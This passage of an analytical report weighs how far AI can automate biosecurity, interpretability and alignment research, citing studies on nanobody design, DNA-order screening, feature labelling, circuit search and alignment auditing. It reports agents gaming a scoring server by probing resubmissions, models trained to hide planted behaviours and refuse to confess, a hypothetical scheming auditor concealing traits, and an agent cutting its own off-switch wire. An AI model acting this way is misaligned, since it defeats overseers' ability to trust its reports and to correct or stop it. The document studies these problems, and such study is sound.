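If the argument from breadth is right, specialised models should do well within one science but need something broader to connect them. The best-known test is the "Virtual Lab" of Swanson and colleagues, published in 2025. Several copies of a general language model played an immunologist, a computational biologist and other members of a research team, with a person giving high-level guidance. The copies held meetings, chose AlphaFold and two other specialised programs, and combined them into a method for redesigning nanobodies, small antibodies like those found in llamas.

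The agents designed 92 altered versions of four existing nanobodies to work against newer variants of the COVID-19 virus. People then made and tested them. Two bound better to a recent variant while still binding strongly to the original virus. The general model supplied the plan and the code but relied on specialised programs to evaluate the proteins. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether a biologist using the same programs could have done the work without the agents, given more time.

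Transformer reports a prediction that agents will routinely call on sets of narrow biological tools and explain the results in plain language. General models already know a lot about laboratory work. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts. But in a study of 153 novices, those with help from a mid-2025 model did not do significantly better at laboratory tasks than those with only the internet, possibly because they lacked the practical skill to follow good advice.

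In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that the line between language models and biological models is blurring. Biosecurity researchers used to think that language models helped novices and biological models helped experts. Coding agents can now run biological models for a user, adapt them to new data, and help build new ones. Many biological models are small enough for a few people to build. For example, three graduate students at MIT built Boltz-1, which matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, in four months.

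If they are right, who built a specialised model, and how, may come to matter more than whether a laboratory uses a specialised model or a general one. A ban on general agents would leave AlphaFold available but might delay its successors. Boltz-1 suggests that the delay would be tolerable, since a few skilled people built it in little time. The blurred line between specialised and general models also makes specialised models harder to keep safe, because an agent that can adapt a model for a vaccine laboratory may also be able to undo its safeguards.

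### Screening orders for DNA

Righetti and colleagues therefore favour checks at the points where a design becomes a physical object. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it. These companies can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and vet the customer before shipping.

In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that screening software missed some AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins because their sequences were no longer similar enough to the originals. The team told the software's makers, who updated it, and the new versions caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. Redesigning a protein and recognising the redesign are both narrow tasks, and specialised tools did both here.

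The word "seemed" matters because the researchers relied on computer predictions and did not make the proteins. Making them would have shown directly which designs the software needed to catch, but nobody should produce working toxins to check a score. Screening also protects only where companies do it. In early 2026, Transformer reported that no US law required it, although two senators had just introduced a bill that would.

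### From binding to protection

A laboratory can find out in days whether an antibody binds to its target. A technician fixes the target to a surface, washes the antibody over it and measures how much sticks. Chai Discovery went from a design to a laboratory result in under two weeks. But an antibody can bind to a virus without stopping it, or stop it in a dish and break down too quickly in the body. It may also cause side effects. Only tests in animals and people can answer these questions.

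Design took up little of the time needed to develop Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the vaccine's design two days later. US regulators authorised it on 18 December, 342 days after the genome was published. A model that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened that period by two days.

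A better model could still save time by choosing a design that is less likely to fail in a trial, but the trial itself would remain. Moderna's had about 30,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo, and the researchers had to wait for some of them to fall ill. In the main analysis, 185 people in the placebo group had caught COVID-19 and 11 in the vaccine group. As the groups were about the same size, the vaccine's efficacy was:

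1 − 11/185 ≈ 94%

The trial could finish within months because the virus was widespread. If surveillance catches a pathogen early, few volunteers would be exposed to it, so better early warning makes this kind of trial harder to run. US regulators can sometimes accept evidence from animals when a human trial would be unethical or impractical, but that again raises the doubt about whether the results carry over to people.

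Manufacturing and distribution then take more time. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. This was partly because of money and politics, and partly because it takes time to build factories, check each batch and get vaccines to clinics.

### Scoring the chain

| Step | Verifiability | Breadth | Required autonomy | What could do it |
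|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and sequencing | Medium | Low | Medium | People and laboratory machines |
| Flagging known pathogens | High | Low | Low | Ordinary software |
| Flagging unknown pathogens | Low | Low | Low | Specialised models and ordinary software, with missed cases hard to count |
| Reviewing flagged reads | Medium | Medium | Low | General models for clear cases, experts for the rest |
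| Confirmation | Medium | Low | Medium | People with a targeted test, if one exists |
| Public decision | Low | High | Low | Officials, perhaps with advice from a general model |
| Screening DNA orders | Low for redesigned proteins, otherwise high | Low | Low | Specialised tools, plus staff to check customers |
| Designing a binding protein | Medium | Low | Low | Specialised models |
| Trials | Low | Medium | Medium | People |
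| Manufacture | Medium | Medium | Medium | People and factories |

The breadth grades are again judgements, because none of these studies ran a proper swap test. Trials get a low grade for verifiability because they are slow and can harm volunteers, even though a good trial gives a very reliable answer. Nothing in the table needs high autonomy, because even in a fast outbreak a person has time to approve a test or a shipment.

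Protein design is the strongest case for specialised models, largely because of the data available. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train, while the public archive of protein structures it learned from took decades and cost about $12 billion. No archive of that quality records which antibodies protect people or which sewage alerts turned out to matter. Specialised models for predicting either would need one, and much of the data would have to come from trials and outbreak investigations that nobody has yet carried out.

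## Interpretability research

Some interpretability research is as easy to check as software repair, because researchers can alter any part of a model and measure what changes. But people mostly want to use interpretability to find out whether a model has aims or habits its developers don't know about, which is harder.

Interpretability researchers extract meaningful features from a model's activity, label them, locate the parts of the model that produce a behaviour, and test those parts by changing them. They also audit models for hidden traits and judge whether an explanation is complete enough to rely on.

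### Extracting and labelling features

When a model reads text, each of its neurons takes a value called an activation. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that each represent one thing. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. A typical version minimises:

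‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|

Here x is the list of activations, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a narrowly specialised model because it works only on the kind of activations it was trained on. Checking how well it reconstructs those activations is quick and takes little compute, but a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the larger model uses the SAE's features. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested whether features matched the variables a model needs for a task. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. The best method was supervised, so people must specify in advance which variable they are looking for.

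Each feature then needs a label. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to score labels automatically. GPT-4 was given passages that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and wrote a short explanation. It then predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation alone, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real values. OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons but acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that people wrote better ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later found high error rates even in the most confident labels. Intervening on the neurons also had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts they supposedly represented.

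Labels are still sometimes plausible but wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose published label was about web development instructions. Passages written to fit the label didn't activate the feature, because it responded to the programming language Dart. Another label described third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

Some methods for scoring feature labels miss errors about how strongly a feature activates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a test on 80 artificial features, each with a correct label and a false one that swapped the passages causing strong and moderate activation. Methods that mostly checked whether a feature was active ranked the correct label higher for at most 22 features. The paper's own method, which accounts for activation strength, did so for all 80. This could matter for safety if, for example,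 a feature responds weakly to jokes about fraud and strongly to real plans.

Better tests also use harder comparisons. If a feature activates on contracts but not court rulings, its label should distinguish between the two, as well as making the easier distinction between contracts and random passages. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore includes passages that activate a similar feature but not the one under test. Two models from different companies write labels and test each other's.

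### A label that is right 90% of the time

Suppose a coding assistant contains a feature labelled "dates in legal documents", and the label correctly predicts 90% of the feature's activations. Most of the rest are harmless, such as those on dates in letters. But one activation in 200 occurs when a prompt contains a date later than the end of the assistant's training, which suggests that the assistant is in real use. In those cases, the feature makes the assistant leave a security check out of its code.

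If testers look at 50 random activations, the chance that none of them is the dangerous case is:

(1 − 1/200)⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

They would need about 600 activations for a 95% chance of seeing this case at least once. Seeing it might not help much, because a label that also covered it would score only 90.5%. Adding the letters would improve the score more.

A label that scores 90% may be accurate enough to help a researcher search thousands of features, but not to support a claim that a feature is harmless, because the score weights every activation equally.

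Agents can look for exceptions instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that proposes competing explanations and writes prompts to test them. Its explanations were better than labels that a model wrote in one attempt. *SAGE* (2025) takes a similar approach, partly because a single attempt often misses features that respond to several patterns. But such an agent would find the security problem only if it varied the date and then examined the resulting code. Choosing what to vary requires knowledge of how software, training and deployment can go wrong, so this task is broader than writing a label.

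### Locating circuits

A circuit is a set of model components and connections that produces a behaviour. Researchers usually locate one by ablation, which means replacing the signals outside the proposed circuit and checking whether the model still gives the same answers. The replacement can be zero, an average, or a signal from another prompt. Search software can test thousands of connections this way without a language model directing it.

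A common score is "faithfulness", which measures how closely the circuit's output matches the whole model's:

F = −average of D(p ‖ q)

Here p is the probability the whole model gives to each possible next word, and q is the probability it gives when only the circuit works normally. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p and q match and grows as they differ more, so a higher F is better.

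The wrong circuit can score higher than the right one because ablation changes the conditions in which the remaining parts work. The parts that perform best under ablation may not be the ones that normally produce the model's behaviour.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by four search methods. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. Choosing at random would be wrong about half the time, so the score is informative but unreliable. In another experiment, they made the circuits by editing known ones. On a task about comparing years, the error rate rose from 4% to 53% when they replaced signals with zeros instead of with signals from other prompts.

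Restoring some of the model's normal signals reversed 96 of 100 selected errors, which is good evidence that the altered conditions helped cause the errors. However, Geng and colleagues also used ablation to decide which circuit was better, so even their standard doesn't directly show how the intact model works.

Researchers can also test search methods on models whose circuits are already known. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained to contain particular circuits. ACDC, a widely used search method, was much better at finding these circuits than an older approach and about as good as a faster one. The models are tiny and each contains only one algorithm, but the paper argues that they are a useful minimum test because a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a leading model.

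MIB also covers larger, naturally trained models, but it scores circuits by faithfulness. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), competitors improved their results by combining methods and removing components with unstable effects. Given Geng and colleagues' results, some of this improvement may come from fitting the score.

### Explaining a circuit, or remembering the answer

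Someone still has to work out what each part of a circuit does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, using 84 of the InterpBench circuits. Their system, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by intervening on the component. The best model sorted 79% of the components correctly into five categories, and another model correctly described the overall task for 83% of the circuits. But the average score for describing individual components was at most 0.59 out of 1.

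The researchers also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code and let it choose its own procedure. It described the overall task as accurately as HyVE did with the same underlying model, but it intervened on the circuit in only 15 cases. It relied on observation in 12 others, and in the remaining 4 it guessed from examples without loading the circuit. Scoring only the final answer therefore gives a correct guess the same credit as a tested explanation.

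HyVE's results varied much more on a natural circuit that adds three numbers in the language model Llama-3-8B. Human judges rated 8 of 10 component descriptions correct when HyVE ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6 with GPT-5.4, and 1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini often misidentified signals that merely accompanied the answer as causes of it.

Agents may also have memorised the answer they are asked to find. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits that people had already analysed. One circuit identifies who receives something in sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to...". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the components and their roles from memory. GPT-5, which they used to judge the explanations,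 had also memorised published findings about the circuit.

The agent never mentioned that it recognised the circuit, and its explanations contained mistakes, so the recognition would have been easy to miss. To test whether the agent used its experiments at all, the researchers mixed the results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so it must have relied partly on the real results, but memory may have helped when less of the mixture was scrambled.

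The published answers could also be wrong, and an agent that noticed an error would lose points for disagreeing with the experts. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but Haklay and colleagues found that it gave that word the most attention in only 42% of 150 passages.

One proposed test doesn't need an answer key. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's behaviour. This can help check whether an agent has grouped components correctly, but not whether it has described their job correctly.

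### Auditing a model for hidden traits

An alignment audit checks whether a model has unwanted aims or behaviours. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden trait and another tries to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an early game with a model that learned to exploit errors in the system used to reward it. Three of four human teams found this trait.

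Software can replay a game from scratch, but human teams can't once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports Anthropic's tests of three kinds of agent. One kind, an investigator, solved the earlier game in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on its first idea. Running many investigators and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the result may be too favourable.

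A second agent wrote tests for behaviours researchers specified, and 88% of its attempts distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third held hundreds of conversations and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to review many suspicious transcripts to identify the behaviours.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or making up citations. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

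| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus software that writes varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a version of the model adjusted to be more honest | 22.3% |

The agent could make ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. If the guesses were all different, only about one in 17 would be correct, even with the best tool. The others weren't necessarily false, because the models could also have had quirks that nobody planted. But AuditBench doesn't measure how often the agent would flag a harmless model, which a developer would need to know before acting on its findings.

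Some tools produced false leads. The "honest" version of a model often made false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agent wasted time investigating. In other cases the agent had good evidence but failed to interpret it. For example, an SAE found features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

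An artificial setting can also affect an audit. According to *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), AI auditors that invent a whole scenario may include inconsistencies or clues that the scenario is a test. The paper proposes starting from a record of a real conversation and letting the auditor continue it.

### Planted and natural traits

Researchers who plant a trait in a model know what they should find, but a planted trait may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) used seven methods to train 61 small models to have unusual behaviours. Models trained in more realistic ways were often harder to interpret, and differences remained after the researchers allowed for how strongly each model showed its behaviour.

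A common reply is that easy tests are still useful when methods fail them. *Pando* (2026), which plants simple decision rules in models, argues that a method that struggles with such rules is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This is a good argument if planting a trait makes it easier, never harder, to find.

But planting a trait can also damage a model in ways that make some tools work worse. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that 80 of Pando's models had lost some conversational ability, and that their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original model's. The researchers retrained the models with a gentler method and tested the logit lens, a tool that reads a model's half-finished computation as if the model were about to produce the next word. The tool tended to improve most at recovering the hidden rule in the models that had regained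 the most general ability.

A tool's failure on a damaged model may therefore be partly due to the damage. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model with a planted trait still resembles the original in other ways, and partly merging it back into the original if it doesn't. That makes the tests more realistic, but nobody can check whether the planted traits resemble natural ones that no audit has found.

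Automated audits can find traits that nobody planted. Anthropic's third agent helped assess Claude Opus 4 before its release and noticed that the model tended to drift into blissful spiritual language in long conversations. But this behaviour was conspicuous, so finding it is weak evidence that an agent would find something a model was trying to hide.

### When the investigator resembles its subject

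A company will often want to use its best model to audit a similar model. The auditor may understand the other model better than a weaker model would, but like any AI checker it may share that model's blind spots. It may also favour reasoning like its own. Khan and colleagues tried to limit this kind of favouritism by having two models judge each explanation and using the lower score.

Using a model from another company helps, but doesn't make the two models independent. Claude and GPT-5, for example, had both memorised the same published circuit.

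A scheming investigator would be more dangerous, because it could find every planted trait in auditing games and then conceal that a real model shared its aims. Good results in the games wouldn't rule this out if the investigator could tell them from real audits.

The importance of similarity between the investigating model and the model it studies depends on how the results are checked. An ablation gives the same result whichever model suggested it, as long as people control the code and confirm that it ran. Automating such experiments can therefore be safe even when the two models are alike. This is much less true when the investigating model chooses which results to report, or when a similar model judges its explanation.

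### Judging whether an explanation is complete

Anthropic's researchers say one of the two main problems with audits is knowing whether they caught everything. As with software flaws, a trait that an agent reports is much easier to confirm than a report that finds nothing.

Auditing games can help estimate how much a clean report is worth. Let h be the chance, before the audit, that a model has a hidden trait, and d the chance that the audit finds it. If the audit never raises false alarms, the chance that a model with a clean report still has the trait is:

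h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h)

AuditBench's best overall result was a d of 58%. With that d and an h of 20%, a clean report lowers the chance to about 10%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was only 22%, which would leave the chance at about 16%. Nobody knows d for natural traits. Repeating the audit with the same agent may not help much, because it could miss the same thing each time.

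Sheshadri and colleagues argue for judging tools by whether they help an investigator find hidden behaviour. This test accounts for cases where a tool reveals good evidence that an agent never uses, and it doesn't require anyone to explain the whole model. On AuditBench, the three best tools only prompted the model in different ways, without looking inside it. But in Anthropic's earlier game, interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both important to the agent's success. Practical tests can therefore guide the choice of tools for a particular kind of model, but they don't show when an investigator can safely stop looking.

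| Subtask | Verifiability | Breadth | Required autonomy | What could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting features | High for reconstruction, low for whether the model uses the features | Low | Low | Specialised models |
| Labelling features | Medium for common cases, low for rare ones | Medium | Low | General models, with automatic tests |
| Locating circuits | Medium | Low | Low | Conventional search software |
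| Testing by intervention | Medium | Medium | Medium | Specialised systems with general models, plus human review |
| Auditing for hidden traits | Medium for a reported trait, low for a clean report | High | Medium | Agents with general models, plus human review |
| Judging completeness | Low | High | Low | People, with advice from AI |

The breadth grades are again judgements. Labelling gets a medium grade because a feature can represent almost anything, from Dart to film titles.

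The evidence on autonomy is mixed. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent with the same model given a fixed set of results and no choice of experiments. The agent did no better overall, although both may have remembered some answers. In Khan and colleagues' study, removing the experiments that tested each proposal lowered accuracy on the overall task by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. But those experiments followed a set procedure in a closed environment. AuditBench's best tools also wrote prompts automatically, because the agent used similar tools poorly on its own. More capable agents may benefit more from autonomy.

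## Alignment research: scored experiments and theory

Carlsmith wants to automate checkable alignment research first. Anthropic tried this twice in 2026, on problems where software could score every attempt, and both times its agents outscored human researchers. It is much less clear what agents can do on problems without a score.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it) and direct work (making a particular AI system more aligned). Cotton-Barratt thinks empirical research is the most obvious fit for today's AI. Anthropic's agents did empirical research and direct work, but people had done most of the conceptual research before the agents started.

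### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI becomes smarter than people, people will have to train systems whose answers they can't reliably judge. Researchers study a small version of this problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model plays the part of the human and labels training examples, sometimes wrongly, for a stronger model. The researchers know the correct labels, so they can measure how much the student lost by having a poor teacher. The measure is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

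PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score after training on correct labels. If that is 80% and the teacher scores 60%, a student that scores 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The student had to learn which of two chatbot replies is better. The agents proposed ideas, trained models, shared their findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server that returned the PGR. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

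The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were partly practising on the test, and 0.97 is probably too high. Results on new tasks are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code. It relied heavily on the student's first guesses, which were poor for code.

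Wen and colleagues also tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training software. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from which reply the student prefers, and Sonnet's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the one in the technical report had a PGR of 0.78. The researchers tested only one idea in one simple way, so other methods might still work at that scale.

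The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One used the fact that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so the student model did not need the teacher model. Agents judging code ran it to see whether it worked. Some worked out correct labels by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had tried hard to make the tests resistant to cheating, but they predicted none of these tricks.

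### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, moved on to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small open model. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip.

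Public benchmarks already existed for these failures. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method closed:

c = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model is honest in 60% of tests and retraining raises this to 70%, c is 25%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of c over three to five benchmarks:

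(c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

Closing 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a score of 17%, whereas the ordinary average would be 34%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero, so an agent can't score well by improving only the easiest one.

Scores rose for all ten failures, although some gains were modest, such as for sycophancy, where the best method closed 26% of the gap. For every failure, the model trained with the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, but even these were probably far smaller than leading models. The retrained models did better in most tests with Petri, an audit in which one AI invents situations meant to provoke the bad behaviour.

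Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities, but its capability check could miss sizeable losses. The check rejected a method only if the loss was too large to be chance, and with so few test questions that usually meant a drop of more than 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

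For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 training methods covering seven of the ten failures. All the researchers had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to describe each method, which Chen and colleagues then ran. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours of searching to surpass the human result.

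Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't see their results and try again. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have more time, resources and incentive to find good ideas. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high.

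In another experiment, 30 runs that started from a human idea scored similarly to 30 that didn't. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But both groups began by reading a survey of published research, which gave them plenty of human guidance. Of the agents' methods for sycophancy, 98% followed the same published approach. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared a core mechanism, training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question.

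A final experiment is closer to what AI companies would want. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The agents had been trying to raise that audit score, so the released model's lead may be larger on other tests.

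### The same model without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the answers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents could not look up the findings because the papers were unpublished, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. Only one question, about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, is close to alignment research. The other was about how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data.

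The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in Anthropic's second study. They had six days, a $3,000 budget for model usage, and extra computing power for experiments. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a bug in the agents' software and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the research engineering.

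The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped these hypotheses after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to detect unfamiliar data and, when they failed, concluded that there was no signal to find. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000.

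The agents also had AI reviewers, which noticed many of the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how good these reviewers were, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have rejected these two papers. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

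The study is small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent, which could have affected the design. They repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures.

### Who chose the question and the metric

| | Weak-to-strong study | Ten failures | Unpublished papers |
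|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question | People | People | People |
| Who decided how to measure progress | People | People | The agents, until experts graded the final paper |
| Feedback during the work | Unlimited scores | A score for each method | Comments and ratings from AI reviewers |
| Outcome | Far above the human baseline | Above the best human ideas | Two rejections |

People chose the question in all three studies, so the metric more likely explains the different outcomes. To build a detector for unfamiliar data, the agent first had to choose which data would be a fair test. It chose badly, and its later experiments couldn't correct the mistake. Anthropic's agents didn't have to make an equivalent choice.

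Anthropic's second study also has evidence of what happens when people choose a metric badly. One team of agents tried to defend a model against hidden instructions using a single benchmark. Its winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. In another experiment, agents spent a week retraining a larger model. Their highest-scoring version closed more of the gap than the eventual winner on nine of ten kinds of failure, but it refused too many harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and included a check for it, without which the agents would have picked a less useful model.

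Kirgis's agents also had to produce work that was new and interesting enough to publish, whereas a method can improve a score without meeting that standard. Giving the same agents the detection question and the authors' own test data would show how much the missing metric mattered. If the agents then built a good detector, the lack of a metric was probably the main obstacle.

A much larger experiment had similar limits. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, almost 1,000 agents produced 936 studies in 12 weeks. Two AI judges compared 202 of them with recent human preprints. The agents' studies averaged 9.0 out of 10 for experimental rigour, against 7.0 for the human preprints, but scored slightly lower than the preprints for novelty and significance. Because the judges were AI, these scores are weak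 evidence of quality. People had set the general research directions, and the agents often chose familiar topics.

### A correct theorem about the wrong property

Theoretical research is less suited to automation than it may seem, because a proof assistant can check every step of a proof but not whether the definitions match what people are worried about.

Suppose researchers worry that an agent will resist attempts to switch it off. At each step t, a signal Bₜ is 1 if someone is pressing the off-button and 0 otherwise, and the agent takes an action aₜ. The researchers call an agent "interruptible" if, at every step:

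Bₜ = 1 ⇒ aₜ = stop

They then prove that an agent is interruptible if it reads the signal Bₜ before every action and stops whenever Bₜ is 1. The proof is that the definition requires nothing when Bₜ is 0, and the agent stops when Bₜ is 1.

An agent could follow this rule and still use its first action to cut the wire to the button. Bₜ would then always be 0, so the agent would satisfy the definition even though nobody could switch it off. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't address the worry that an agent might prevent its own shutdown.

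The researchers could require that the agent's actions never change the chance that someone presses the button. That would forbid the agent from cutting the wire, but also from doing its job well, because people are less likely to switch off a useful agent. A better definition would have to separate acceptable ways of influencing people from unacceptable ones, and a proof assistant cannot determine which ways should count as acceptable.

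AI could still help by looking for counterexamples, since anyone can check the wire example once someone has thought of it. But the mathematical model contains no wire, so software that searches only the model wouldn't find the example, and someone has to notice what the researchers left out.

### Training AI for work without a score

Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong methods could eventually help train agents to judge these fuzzier tasks. It is difficult to know whether a method has worked, though, because computing a PGR requires correct labels, and nobody has them for the hardest questions in alignment. Researchers discovered the second-best method's failure on code only by comparing the results with known answers, so a similar failure on those questions could go unnoticed.

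Some researchers want to improve AI's conceptual reasoning directly, because weakness in this area seems to hold back alignment research more than work on making AI more capable. Critics reply that the two kinds of research share many obstacles, so AI that reasons better about questions without clear answers would also be better at designing more powerful AI. More powerful AI would then arrive sooner, leaving less time for slower work such as campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify how companies use computing power.

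A narrower target, such as philosophy, may not avoid this. Training on logic problems has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests, and asking models to think step by step has helped with many kinds of task. These examples suggest that a conceptual skill may depend on general ones, so a technique for improving one skill may improve many. If a technique made a model much better at philosophy without improving its other reasoning, that would be good evidence against the critics. If the critics are right, it will be hard to build a specialised model for alignment theory.

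Critics also argue that trust may be a bigger obstacle than skill to relying on an AI's conceptual research, because developers can't yet reliably prevent simpler problems such as sycophancy.

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer (2025) proposes training agents for truth-seeking as a way to get reliable conclusions without knowing them in advance. Graders would reward an agent for how it investigates a question, for example whether it identifies the important uncertainties and changes its mind when the evidence changes. They would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, so that agents don't learn to flatter them. Developers would then ask several of these agents for advice on harder questions, such as whether to release a model.

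Developers could check that the training had worked by withholding everything published after 2020 and seeing whether the agents forecast later events or rediscover later results. Clymer expects better conclusions than people would reach by themselves, but not perfect advice. He assumes that the agents aren't seriously misaligned to begin with and won't become so as their research gets harder. He suggests that agents could monitor each other and correct any that start to drift.

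One of several objections from readers was that a scheming agent could behave well only on work that people can grade, which is also a problem for Carlsmith's plan. Preventing the agent from recognising which work people can grade might mean withholding so much knowledge that it would be of little use. Clymer accepts that his proposal fails if agents are scheming, so this objection mainly shows how much other alignment work has to succeed before the proposal can work.

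Another reader objected that the danger is research with subtle errors, which can take longer to find than the work would take to redo. Clymer replied that agents trained to look for such errors will find them, as long as people can identify them too. This reply doesn't cover the errors people consistently miss, which most concern Bowkis and colleagues.

A third objection was that many agents would have confused or changeable goals, rather than being either honest or scheming. The reader doubted that a group of them would keep each other on task, because most groups of people asked to solve alignment would eventually drift to something else. Clymer answered that human institutions often get by despite such problems and that AI could be better aligned than most people. But groups of AI agents don't have the track record that human institutions have.

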